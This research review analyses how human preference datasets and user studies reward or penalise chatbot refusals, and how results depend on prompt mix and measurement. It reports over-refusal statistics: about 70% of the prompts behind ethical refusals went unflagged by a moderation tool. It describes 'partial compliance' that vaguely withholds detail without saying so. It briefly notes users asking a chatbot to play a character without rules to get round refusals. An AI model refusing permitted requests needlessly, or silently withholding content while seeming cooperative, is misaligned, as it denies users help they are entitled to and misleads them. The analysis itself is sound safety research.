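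Multiplying κ by relevance can hide a strong preference that matters for safety but applies to few pairs. Findeis and colleagues found that one answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of those, a κ of 0.74, but the trait's preference strength was only 0.005. They weight by relevance because this rare trait would otherwise rank as the most encouraged in the dataset, ahead of structured formatting, which applied to 7,082 pairs. That is sensible for a general description of a dataset, but a safety analyst should report κ and relevance separately, because a strong preference on a few dangerous prompts can matter more than a mild one on thousands of harmless ones.

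### Why results must be split by prompt

All of these measures can mislead if the analyst pools harmful and harmless prompts. In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, each pair compares a refusal with an answer that complies, there are no ties, and length has no effect. The refusal wins 80% of the time on the 200 harmful prompts and 15% of the time on the 800 harmless ones.

| Prompts | Pairs | Refusal wins | Win rate | β | Win-rate change | Trait preference strength |
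|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 160 | 80% | 1.39 | +60 points | 0.60 |
| Harmless | 800 | 120 | 15% | −1.73 | −70 points | −0.70 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | −0.94 | −44 points | −0.44 |

The last two columns match because exactly one answer in every pair refuses and length plays no part. These raters prefer warranted refusals by four to one and penalize over-refusals, which is what most developers would want. The pooled figures still show a preference against refusal because they depend as much on the mix of prompts as on the raters. If more than 54% of the pairs had been on harmful prompts, the same raters would have preferred refusals overall.

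Separate win rates for harmful and harmless prompts solve the problem in this example. In the regression, the analyst can do the same by adding a variable h, which is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one:

Pr(y = 1) = sigmoid(α + βz + δhz + γx).

β is now the preference for refusal on harmless prompts, −1.73, and δ is how much that preference changes on harmful prompts, 3.12. Their sum is the preference for refusal on harmful prompts, 1.39, as in the table. The prompt's harmfulness does not need a separate term, because both answers respond to the same prompt and, once their order is random, its harmfulness alone cannot favour A or B.

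Results split in this way are sensitive to errors in the prompt labels. If the judge wrongly marks 10% of the harmless prompts as harmful, the harmful group gains 80 pairs in which refusals mostly lose, and the refusal win rate in that group drops from 80% to 61%. The rate in the harmless group stays at 15%. When harmful prompts are the minority, the analyst should therefore spend most of the checking time on prompts that the judge marked as harmful.

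### Confounding, context and lost signal

A win-rate change shows that a trait is correlated with winning, not that raters chose answers because of it. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain why a refusal lost, but other differences between the answers can. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers come from different models, and a model that refuses often might also write duller prose. Adding a term for each model to the regression removes stable differences between models. This matters less for HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, because one model wrote almost all of the answers.

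Kireyev notes that Pasch's win rates make no causal adjustment. *RAW* gets closer to a causal estimate by using the randomness in chatbots' answers. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compares those conversations and records whether the user sends another message. This cannot replace a win rate because users aren't choosing between two answers. But a developer who samples several answers to each prompt could apply the same idea by collecting votes on pairs in which one model refused once and complied once. Even then, the two answers would differ in tone and detail as well as in refusal.

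Another weakness of the discovery method is that it embeds answers without their prompts, so "I can't help with that" has the same embedding whether the user asked about a bomb or a frozen laptop. The alternative answer often reveals the topic, but not always. Movva and colleagues tested whether including prompts would help, using AUC to measure how well a model predicts the raters' choices (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaged over the datasets, adding the prompt and its interactions with the answer raised the AUC of predictions from embeddings by less than 0.01. On HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674, so the prompt probably matters more there.

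The amount of the raters' behaviour that the features capture also varies widely. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the same data to estimate the best achievable prediction, and compared the features with it.

| | AUC from features | AUC from reward model | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average of five datasets | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

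The last column compares how far each AUC lies above 0.5, and the 67% is the average of the five datasets' shares. On HH-RLHF, that distance is 0.087 for the features and 0.289 for the reward model. Much of the loss there occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full answer embeddings reach an AUC of only 0.647.

A weak effect for refusal in HH-RLHF may therefore reflect the features used rather than the raters' preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the features miss little of the predictable signal. The low share they capture on HH-RLHF does not prove that the refusal feature itself is poor, because the features may be missing something else, such as whether an answer fits the earlier conversation. To find out, an analyst can label refusals and harm directly, using a judge that reads the whole conversation, and rerun the regression on those labels.

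## What the measurements show across datasets

PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF reward refusing a harmful request, whereas Chatbot Arena and the Tulu 3 mixture reward fulfilling it. PRISM's participants also give lower ratings to chatbots that decline, but mostly for withholding opinions and information, which has little to do with harm. Refusals are too rare in Community Alignment and the Reddit data to measure a preference.

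The table lists the main safety-related features that Movva and colleagues found, with length held constant. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ in the feature. A win-rate change of −31 points means an answer with the feature wins roughly 35% of comparisons and the other answer wins 65%. A negative change can be good or bad for safety depending on the feature, so the last column shows which.

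| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Win-rate change (points) | Prevalence | Labels favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% | Complying |
| Chatbot Arena | Frames things cautiously, with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 | 22% | Fewer caveats |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% | Sexual content |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives a generic one-sentence refusal | −8 | 4% | Complying |
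| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% | Refusing |
| HH-RLHF | Gives no actionable harmful or unethical advice | +14 | 9% | Less harmful advice |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% | Direct answers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% | Refusing |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Explains how to commit or conceal wrongdoing | −30 | 19% | Less harmful advice |
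| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing (a separate, similar feature) | −21 | 16% | Refusing |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Replies briefly, without explanation or guidance | −28 | 16% | Explanation |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives definite guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% | Guidance |
| PRISM | Informs instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the message | +44 | 23% | Answering |
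| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% | Engaging |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal, non-partisan tone | +9 | 10% | Neutrality |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% | Complying |

The directions of the effects are easier to compare than their sizes, because "refuses" may describe somewhat different answers in each dataset. Movva and colleagues measured twelve traits in the same way across five datasets. Preferences in Chatbot Arena and Reddit were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For instance, flippant jokes help an answer in Chatbot Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. However, the twelve traits did not include refusing a harmful request. Finding out whether PKU-SafeRLHF rewards refusal more strongly than HH-RLHF would require applying one judge, with one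 definition of refusal, to both.

### Where the labels reward harmlessness

PKU-SafeRLHF has the strongest preference for harmlessness. Answers that fulfil a harmful request lose about two thirds of their comparisons with answers that refuse, and 27% of pairs contain this contrast, compared with 9% in HH-RLHF. Such pairs are expected to be common in a dataset whose prompts cover many categories of harm. The strength of the preference is more surprising, because it appears in the combined label, where annotators could let helpfulness outweigh harm. The three harmful-compliance features overlap, since a guide to hiding a crime also fulfils a harmful request, so their effects should not be added.

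The annotators did not reward every refusal, though. Brief replies without explanation lose 28 points even at equal length, and answers that give definite guidance gain 9 points over those that hedge or refuse. Perhaps annotators wanted the chatbot to explain why it was declining a dangerous request, and to answer properly when it could do so safely. This is a guess, because the features don't take the prompt into account, but an analyst could test it on pairs in which both answers refuse and only one explains why.

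In HH-RLHF, an answer that engages with a violent or illegal request beats one that refuses about 43% of the time, so workers tended to prefer refusals, as expected from their instructions. The preference is modest, but the features are noisy, and noise of this kind usually makes a measured preference look weaker than it is. Workers also favoured a neutral tone without profanity, by 14 points.

Some of this preference has nothing to do with refusing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), a study of reward models trained on HH-RLHF, includes a conversation in which a user reports feeling much better when drunk. Neither of the two answers is a refusal. The chosen one suggests deep breaths or mindfulness as an alternative to alcohol, while in the rejected one the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking.

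In the same dataset, answers that express uncertainty or deflect also lose 14 points of win rate, and they appear in 23% of pairs. Multiplying a trait's win-rate change by its prevalence gives roughly the number of extra wins or losses per 100 pairs, which is trait preference strength multiplied by 100. Refusing violent or illegal requests adds about 1.3 wins per 100 pairs, while expressing uncertainty or deflecting adds about 3.2 losses. HH-RLHF as a whole therefore penalises evasive answers more than it rewards these refusals. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on it may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even where it is justified, and they cite earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence.

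### Where the labels penalise refusal

Voters on Chatbot Arena penalize refusals, and refusal has a larger effect than any other feature. Markdown formatting such as headings and lists, by comparison, adds 19 points. Voters also dislike caution that stops short of refusal. Movva and colleagues count three of the five features with the largest effects as potentially unsafe.

Findeis and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their named traits. They measured a trait preference strength of −0.05 for refusing, −0.07 for an avoidant tone and −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty. Movva and colleagues' figures imply nearly the same strength for refusing, since −31 points times 16% is also about −0.05. The close match is partly luck, because only Movva and colleagues held length constant and the two teams identified refusals differently. Still, both teams found that refusals lose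 by a wide margin, using quite different methods.

Neither figure separates warranted refusals from over-refusals. Movva and colleagues concluded that, in the pairs where their refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were correct and the competing answers were often unsafe. But the examples they print are all requests for fiction. One is for a script that dwells on a cartoon character's indigestion, and another is for an interview hinting that a plane-crash survivor ate the other passengers. A developer may well want a chatbot to decline these, but declining them prevents far less harm than declining to explain how to build a weapon. Pairs where the feature was weaker could also include over-refusals. The 31-point figure is good evidence that Chatbot Arena voters dislike refusals, but much weaker evidence about how they would vote on instructions for serious violence.

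PRISM's participants penalise refusal too. Informative answers gain 44 points over refusals and brief acknowledgements, the largest safety-related effect in the table. Substantive answers about abortion gain 11 points, and answers without real information on Israel and Palestine lose 18, although each of these features occurs in only a few per cent of pairs. Asserting definite opinions loses 8 points and neutral discussion of religion gains 9, so participants seem to have wanted the chatbot to discuss contested topics without pushing its own opinions.

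This preference is compatible with a strong commitment to safety. A participant could want a full account of the abortion debate and still want the chatbot to refuse to help someone threaten a clinic. Findeis and colleagues also found that participants in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena prefer longer, more confident and more factually correct answers, but PRISM's participants prefer more polite and less casual language.

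The Tulu 3 mixture favours answers that violate content guidelines over refusals by 10 points, and it penalises answers that mention being an AI by 20 points. This matters to anyone who trains on the mixture, whatever the origin of the labels. But it is not firm evidence of what people prefer, because some of the labels may come from AI judges.

The differences in prevalence also matter when a developer mixes datasets. In an equal mixture of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, refusals would lose about 5 net comparisons per 100 pairs from Chatbot Arena and gain only about 1.3 per 100 from HH-RLHF, so on balance the mixture would discourage refusing. This rough calculation treats the two refusal features as equivalent. It also ignores the prompts, and a reward model that takes them as input could learn to score refusals differently for different kinds of request.

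### Chatbot Arena votes without the refusals

Movva and colleagues found that voters favoured sexual content even after accounting for the possibility that they were only voting against refusals. The preference persisted when the refusal feature was added to the regression alongside the feature for avoiding sexual content. The effect was also unchanged when they used a language model to find every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, removed those pairs (8.8% of the data), and reran the analysis.

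Among pairs in which neither chatbot explicitly declines, voters still lean towards the more sexual answer, so dislike of refusals cannot explain the whole result. A developer who deleted all the refusals from Chatbot Arena data would still leave at least one preference that many safety policies oppose.

The test removes only explicit refusals. The broader refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, nearly twice the share that Movva and colleagues removed. Some of the remaining answers may sidestep a request without saying so. A chatbot asked for a sexual scene might write a chaste one. A voter who picks the sexual version may be rewarding the chatbot for following instructions, which is harder to separate from a taste for sexual content. To tell them apart, an analyst could check whether sexual answers also win when the user did not ask for them.

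Movva and colleagues extend their conclusion from sexual content to toxic answers in general. They may be right, but they describe a check only for the sexual-content feature, and sexual fiction is not harmful in the way that advice on concealing a crime is. The best additional evidence is the large majority that Findeis and colleagues found for more offensive answers, but it rests on only 70 pairs. Their analysis also did not remove refusals, so some of the less offensive answers may have been refusals. Repeating the refusal-removal test on answers involving violence, crime and insults would show how far the conclusion extends.

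### What near-zero results can mean

A near-zero result can mean that raters are indifferent to safety, that few pairs differ in safety, or that opposite preferences cancel out. Prevalence, meaning how often the answers in a pair differ in a trait, helps to tell these apart, because frequent differences give raters many chances to reward or punish the trait.

Rarity explains the small trait preference strengths for offensiveness and refusal on Chatbot Arena, where clear majorities rest on few pairs.

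Opposing preferences are more likely to cancel out in HH-RLHF, where a feature for offering apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of addressing the prompt has an effect of only −3 points. The feature is active in 26% of pairs, so the answers differ on it often enough for a larger effect to show. The harmlessness workers had reason to favour such answers, and the helpfulness workers had reason to reject them. If the trait were equally common in both collections, hypothetical effects of +30 points among the harmlessness pairs and −15 among the helpfulness pairs would average out at about −3. An analyst could easily get the real figures by running the regression on each collection separately.

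Oprea and Bâra found refusals in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF, which may look like stronger evidence of indifference. They concluded that refusal does little to distinguish chosen from rejected texts. When they added each of four features separately to a text-only reward model, the refusal indicator helped least, raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.76, while a toxicity score raised it to 0.80. Rejected texts also had slightly more extreme toxicity scores than chosen ones.

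But we should expect similar refusal rates even if raters have a clear preference on dangerous requests. When both answers refuse, the pair adds equally to the two rates. The gap therefore depends only on pairs in which exactly one answer refuses, and it equals the trait preference strength. The preference that Movva and colleagues found for refusing violent or illegal requests would produce a gap of only about 1.3 percentage points. Penalties for needless refusals in the helpfulness collection could shrink the gap further.

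The rates are also hard to believe. HH-RLHF consists largely of ordinary requests for help, so nearly three quarters of its answers are unlikely to be refusals. Chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected texts 940, and the printed examples include the whole conversation. Oprea and Bâra may therefore have counted refusals anywhere in the dialogue, most of which is identical in both texts. If so, a refusal in an earlier turn would count for both and hide differences in the final answer. Their finding shows that pooled refusal rates predict HH-RLHF labels poorly, but it is weak evidence that raters were indifferent to refusal.

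In PKU-SafeRLHF, soft or euphemistic language that avoids explicitly coercive or illegal terms gains only 2 points, with a prevalence of 22%. Annotators may have been indifferent to it, because a politely worded plan to pressure someone can be as harmful as a blunt one. Alternatively, the feature may combine safer advice, which they rewarded, with harmful advice in gentler words, which they did not. Reading a sample of these pairs alongside the dataset's severity grades would help distinguish these explanations.

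Two other results on Chatbot Arena are harder to interpret. An answer gains only 1 point for producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, at a prevalence of 8%, even though it loses 31 points for refusing and 14 for avoiding sexual content. Voters are probably not indifferent, because the other two features show clear preferences on the same subjects. Opposing effects may cancel out, or the feature's description may be inaccurate. An answer also loses 3 points for claiming that the chatbot can generate images instead of admitting that it can't. Voters evidently do not reward every claim to be able to help, perhaps because they can see that no image has arrived. Only 7 of the 22 Chatbot Arena features predict votes after correction for multiple tests, so effects this small may be noise.

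On Reddit, cautionary and corrective advice has no effect on a comment's chance of being preferred, although the two comments differ in it in 11% of pairs. Readers may not care about caution, or they may welcome it in a forum about electrical repairs and dislike it in one for jokes, so that the effects cancel out. Estimating the effect separately for each type of forum could distinguish these explanations. Either way, the result concerns ordinary advice between people and is weak evidence about how a chatbot should handle a dangerous request.

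Community Alignment has no refusal feature, so its labels can't show a preference for or against refusing. Its annotators do favour practical suggestions over answers that turn the request into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique, by 36 points. They may find such critiques irrelevant to the request rather than object to ethics. The dataset also penalises mentions of environmental sustainability, by 34 points, and Movva and colleagues' examples suggest that these mentions were irrelevant, as when a user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit and the chatbot recommended thrift shopping. Unrequested safety advice might lose for the same reason, and a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to mark down such advice even where it is needed.

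Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so it also allows a more direct test of whether opposing preferences cancel out in the average. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate coefficient and estimated the average and the spread. For avoiding any mention of food, the average was 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.07, so nearly everyone was close to indifferent. A wide spread around that average would have meant that annotators disagreed. For practical suggestions without ethical critique, the average was 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.22. If annotators' preferences follow a bell curve, only about 4% leaned against such responses.

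Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo probably also differed little over safety when annotating MultiPref, whose prompts come partly from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the three on the same pairs, and the five traits with the largest gaps all concerned length, formatting or formality. The fifth-largest gap was 0.06 in trait preference strength, so the gaps for refusal and harm were at most 0.06. But a gap of that size could hide a real disagreement about the few pairs in which one answer refuses, since refusal has a strength of only −0.05 on Chatbot Arena despite a clear majority against it. Comparing the groups on those pairs alone would show whether they disagree.

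## Why Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals

When one answer on Chatbot Arena refuses and the other complies, voters tend to pick the one that complies, by 31 points in Movva and colleagues' estimate. Three explanations seem plausible, and each calls for a different remedy. Voters are judging responses to their own requests, so they may mark down refusals because they wanted an answer. In that case, a developer needs different judges. Many refusals may be unnecessary, and any sensible judge would mark those down, so the developer would need to make fewer of them. Voters might also accept more refusals if the developer made the wording less curt or preachy.

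### How heavily refusals lose

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes from single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest into five kinds. In an ethical refusal, the chatbot declines because of safety, law or propriety. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the ability or the information, such as the current gold price. Answers with ethical or technical disclaimers raise the same concerns but still attempt the task, and normal answers contain no refusal or disclaimer. An answer that declines a request but offers a legal alternative still counts as a refusal.

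The classifier correctly labelled about 88% of the answers held back from training. Pasch picked the labelled examples from pairs that contained stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it may do worse on unusually worded refusals. The classifier's mistakes probably mix some ordinary answers in with the refusals, which would make the measured penalty too small.

| Kind of answer | Number | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
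|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

The win rates of 8% for ethical refusals and 36% for normal answers count ties as non-wins. Without ties, ethical refusals win 14% of votes and normal answers win 52%. If each tie counts as half a win, the rates are about 28% and 52%. The 14% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about −1.8.

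All of these averages include contests in which both models refused. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of votes and technical refusals won 13%. Even if half of the votes on those ethical refusals were ties, the refusals would have won 8% of the rest.

Pasch also ran a regression that controls for the two models competing, the type of answer the rival gave, and the length of both answers. An ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowers it by 21. Differences in answer length or model strength therefore can't explain the penalty.

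These refusals do far worse than the 31-point effect implies, probably because the two studies define refusal differently. Movva and colleagues' refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs and includes milder ways of declining, whereas ethical refusals make up under 3% of the answers in Pasch's data.

### Judging an answer to one's own request

Chatbot Arena users vote partly on whether they got what they asked for, and the votes on technical refusals suggest that this matters a great deal. A chatbot that says it has no access to current prices, for example, isn't judging the user, but it still loses most of its decided votes.

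The people who vote on risky prompts are also the people who chose to send them. To account for this choice, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated a discrete-choice model. Such a model assigns each option a value and is used to infer what people care about from their choices; the Bradley-Terry model is a simple example. Their model jointly covers whether a user sends a safe or a risky prompt and which chatbot's answer the user prefers, given that a chatbot may refuse.

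It makes sense to estimate users' choice of prompts and their votes together, because the same tastes affect both. People who like risky content send more risky prompts and also mind refusals more, so an analyst who looked only at votes on risky prompts would mistake their tastes for those of all visitors. People who expect a refusal may not bother to ask, so the mix of prompts in a dataset also depends partly on how strict people expect chatbots to be.

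Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary chatbots give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refuse more often. Those refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Imposing the same moderation policy on every model could remove that advantage and concentrate the market among proprietary developers. These market outcomes are projections from a model of how people choose, since visitors to Chatbot Arena can't see which chatbot they are voting for. Still, they suggest that users who vote for the answer that complies can be choosing the weaker model.

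However, people can dislike a refusal even when they did not write the request. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions chosen by the researchers. Some of the answers were true, some were false and, for most participants, a few were refusals. In the refusals, the chatbot said only that it was unable to answer, sometimes adding that it had found too little information or conflicting information, and never mentioned safety or ethics.

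Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones, and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, so they had some sense of the errors but still preferred false answers to refusals. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5. Participants also did not rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions.

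The annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF hadn't written their prompts either, and they favoured refusals of harmful requests. However, they had instructions to weigh harm, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants rated their own satisfaction. The prompts also differed, so this comparison isn't conclusive. A direct test would show existing pairs of Chatbot Arena responses to people who hadn't written the prompts, and ask half of them to choose the better answer and the other half to choose what a chatbot ought to have done.

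### Whether the refusals were warranted

Many of the refusals that voters punished were probably needless. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and advice on illegal acts. The tool left 70% of them unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

That figure is a rough guide to over-refusal because the tool can miss a subtly harmful request or flag a violent scene in a story that a chatbot might reasonably write.

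Refusals won 11% of votes when the prompt was flagged and 7% when it was not. The rate was 15% for prompts flagged for illicit activity and 17% for those flagged for hate, although the hate figure is based on only 41 refusals. Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate.

Another possible reason for the higher rates is that the rival chatbot is more likely to refuse a plainly dangerous request too, and a refusal does much better against another refusal than against a full answer. Suppose voters judge refusals the same way whatever the prompt. Against an answer that complies, a refusal always wins 4% of votes, loses 64% and ties 32%, while two refusals tie 60% of the time and each win 20%. A refusal's results would then depend only on how often the rival refuses.

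| Prompts | Rivals that also refuse (assumed) | Predicted wins, losses, ties | Pasch's wins, losses, ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 20% | 7%, 55%, 38% | 7%, 55%, 38% |
| Flagged | 45% | 11%, 44%, 45% | 11%, 43%, 45% |
| Flagged for illicit activity | 69% | 15%, 34%, 51% | 15%, 34%, 51% |

The close match shows that Pasch's figures are compatible with voters who ignore how dangerous a request is. It does not prove that voters ignore the danger, because the assumed shares were chosen to fit the figures. An analyst could settle the question by keeping only pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, then comparing flagged and unflagged prompts.

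On either reading, over-refusal explains only part of the penalty for refusing. If refusals of unflagged prompts had won as often as refusals of flagged ones, their overall win rate would have risen from 8% to 11%, still far below the 36% for normal answers. Even on prompts about illicit activity, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won.

The results for individual categories may be unreliable. Refusals of sexual and violent prompts did worst, winning 5% of votes, but those two categories have identical shares of wins, losses and ties despite containing 42 and 234 refusals. The two categories for illicit activity, one specific to violent acts, also match each other exactly. These matches may reflect coincidence, overlap or a copying error.

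An experiment can vary whether a refusal is warranted by changing the user's motive and keeping the request the same. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each, with a motive to adopt for each request. One request was for ways to light a fire without matches. Some participants were asked to imagine preparing for a camping trip, and others to imagine planning a crime and wanting to be able to burn the evidence. Participants then rated answers that GPT-4o had written in advance, using seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

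The motive had a negligible effect on the ratings overall. Participants preferred full compliance even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. In a further analysis, Zheng and colleagues found that participants given a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a refusal than those given a harmless one. If users mainly objected to unwarranted refusals, one would expect the opposite.

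The experiment is weaker evidence about dangerous requests than it may seem. Every request looked innocent, and the researchers had screened the answers for harmful content, so participants playing the criminal saw ordinary advice about lighting fires. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role. Participants may have liked a useful answer and forgotten the criminal purpose they were supposed to have.

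### The wording of a refusal

Some of the penalty depends on how a chatbot declines. Among ethical refusals, Pasch found that longer ones and those closer in content to the user's prompt won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity added 1.6 points to the win rate, and the same increase in length added 9. Pasch seems to have measured the standard deviation of length across all answers, most of which are much longer than a refusal. If so, a refusal would need several extra paragraphs to gain those 9 points, and it would still win far less often than a normal answer.

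The disclaimers are a better test of whether voters object to moral language. In Pasch's regression, the penalty for an ethical disclaimer was 7 points, about a fifth of the penalty for an ethical refusal. Voters evidently mind a warning about gambling much less when the chatbot still supplies the betting formula they wanted.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem moralising or patronising. But if moral language were the main reason, ethical disclaimers should also do worse than technical ones, and users penalise them slightly less (7 points against 10). Another explanation is that users compare the two kinds of refusal with different kinds of answer. No chatbot without access to live data can give today's gold price, so the other chatbot's answer may be little better than an admission of ignorance. When a chatbot refuses on ethical grounds, the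 other often supplies exactly what the user asked for.

*Let Them Down Easy!* compares ways of declining more directly. It uses five types of answer:

- A direct refusal declines in a few words.
- An explained refusal adds a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related, safer help.
- Partial compliance gives general information without usable detail, and never mentions that it is holding anything back.
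- Full compliance answers the request completely.

Compared with full compliance, direct refusals, explained refusals, redirections and partial compliance all lowered satisfaction, helpfulness and willingness to use the chatbot again. Direct refusals lowered them most, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between.

Partial compliance achieves this partly by concealment. Zheng and colleagues say it creates an illusion of compliance, since the answer is deliberately vague but seems cooperative. A user with a legitimate need might waste time on it or conclude that nothing more specific exists. A chatbot could give the same general information and say openly that it was leaving out the details. The experiment did not include that version, so it can't separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of not disclosing the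 omission.

Explaining refusals also has limits. When Nahar and colleagues included only two refusals among the 18 answers, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily be chance. Even the explained refusals that scored 1.91 were rated well below false answers. A good reason seems to make people somewhat more patient with refusals, but that patience runs out quickly if a chatbot refuses often.

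Chatbots have also changed how they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models, about 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason, while 39% included some substitute help and 55% offered to help with something else.

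Judging by Zheng and colleagues' results, the substitute help should reduce the penalty for refusing, while fewer apologies might increase it. Li and colleagues did not measure how users react to these changes, so a developer can't assume that the penalty in the older votes Pasch studied is the same for current chatbots.

### What users do after a refusal

Votes record a preference between two answers, but most people who use a chatbot see only one. In *RAW*, Kireyev measures whether a refusal makes them leave by comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

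1. Take conversations whose first prompt carries some risk according to a moderation tool. Record whether the first answer refused and whether the user then sent another message.
2. From the prompt's text and risk score, estimate how likely the chatbot was to refuse.
3. Estimate how likely the user was to continue after a refusal, and how likely after compliance.
4. For each conversation with a refusal, compare what the user did with the prediction for compliance. Correct the predictions using conversations in which the chatbot complied with similar prompts, then average the differences.

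One prompt asks for an episode based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. It appears ten times in the data for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. One user who was refused had an estimated 29% chance of continuing if the model had complied. That user left, which raises the estimate of how much refusing reduces users' chance of continuing.

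Kireyev studied 19 combinations of model and traffic source, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by between 3 points (GPT-4o on mostly risky traffic) and 17 points (the March 2023 version of GPT-4). The other six showed no clear effect. In some of these the effect is probably close to zero, as with GPT-4.1-mini, where the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to +0.3 points. For GPT-3.5-turbo the interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2 points, which is too wide to tell whether refusals raised or lowered the share.

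Adjusting for the prompts changed some estimates a lot. With Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, users who received a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue than other users. After adjustment, the gap was 3 points and no longer statistically significant. Refusals are concentrated on risky prompts, and people who send such prompts tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does, so most of the unadjusted gap was due to the prompts rather than the refusals. Adjustment changed the estimates much less for the older GPT-4 models.

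The vote penalty need not shrink by a similar factor. The same person judges both answers in a vote, so a user's restlessness can't make a refusal lose to the other answer. Pasch's two unadjusted averages come from different sets of prompts, but they understate the penalty because refusals are often paired with other refusals, which spares them some losses. When Pasch controls for the competing answer and the other factors, the estimated penalty grows from 28 points to 37.

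The Koala result is a more serious concern for comparisons between groups of refusals. Ethical and technical refusals respond to different requests from different people, as do refusals of flagged and unflagged prompts, so part of any gap between such groups may come from the prompts or users rather than the kind of refusal. Measuring those gaps properly would require votes on refusals and full answers to closely matched prompts.

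Most users who sent another message after a refusal still wanted an answer to their original request, so continuing the conversation does not mean they were content. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example by asking the chatbot to play a character without rules, compared with 6.5% of messages after the chatbot had complied. In the GPT-3.5-turbo logs, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the chatbot answer again, often with what it had just refused to produce. These follow-up messages fit the idea that voters punish refusals for withholding the answer.

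The penalty for refusing also depended on the audience and the wording. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points on general traffic and 2.9 on mostly risky traffic, perhaps because people who often send risky prompts are used to refusals. One version of GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points with short refusals and 9.6 with long ones. Longer refusals did better here, as they did in Pasch's votes, but they still drove some users away.

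### Satisfaction and what a chatbot should do

Votes against refusals may show only that users were dissatisfied with the response, not that they oppose safety measures. A person can prefer an answer without wanting every chatbot to give it to everyone. For example, a user who asks for help writing a threatening letter may be pleased to get it, but the letter's recipient doesn't get to vote. Pasch cites survey evidence that people generally support safeguards against harmful content, and takes no position on how often chatbots should refuse.

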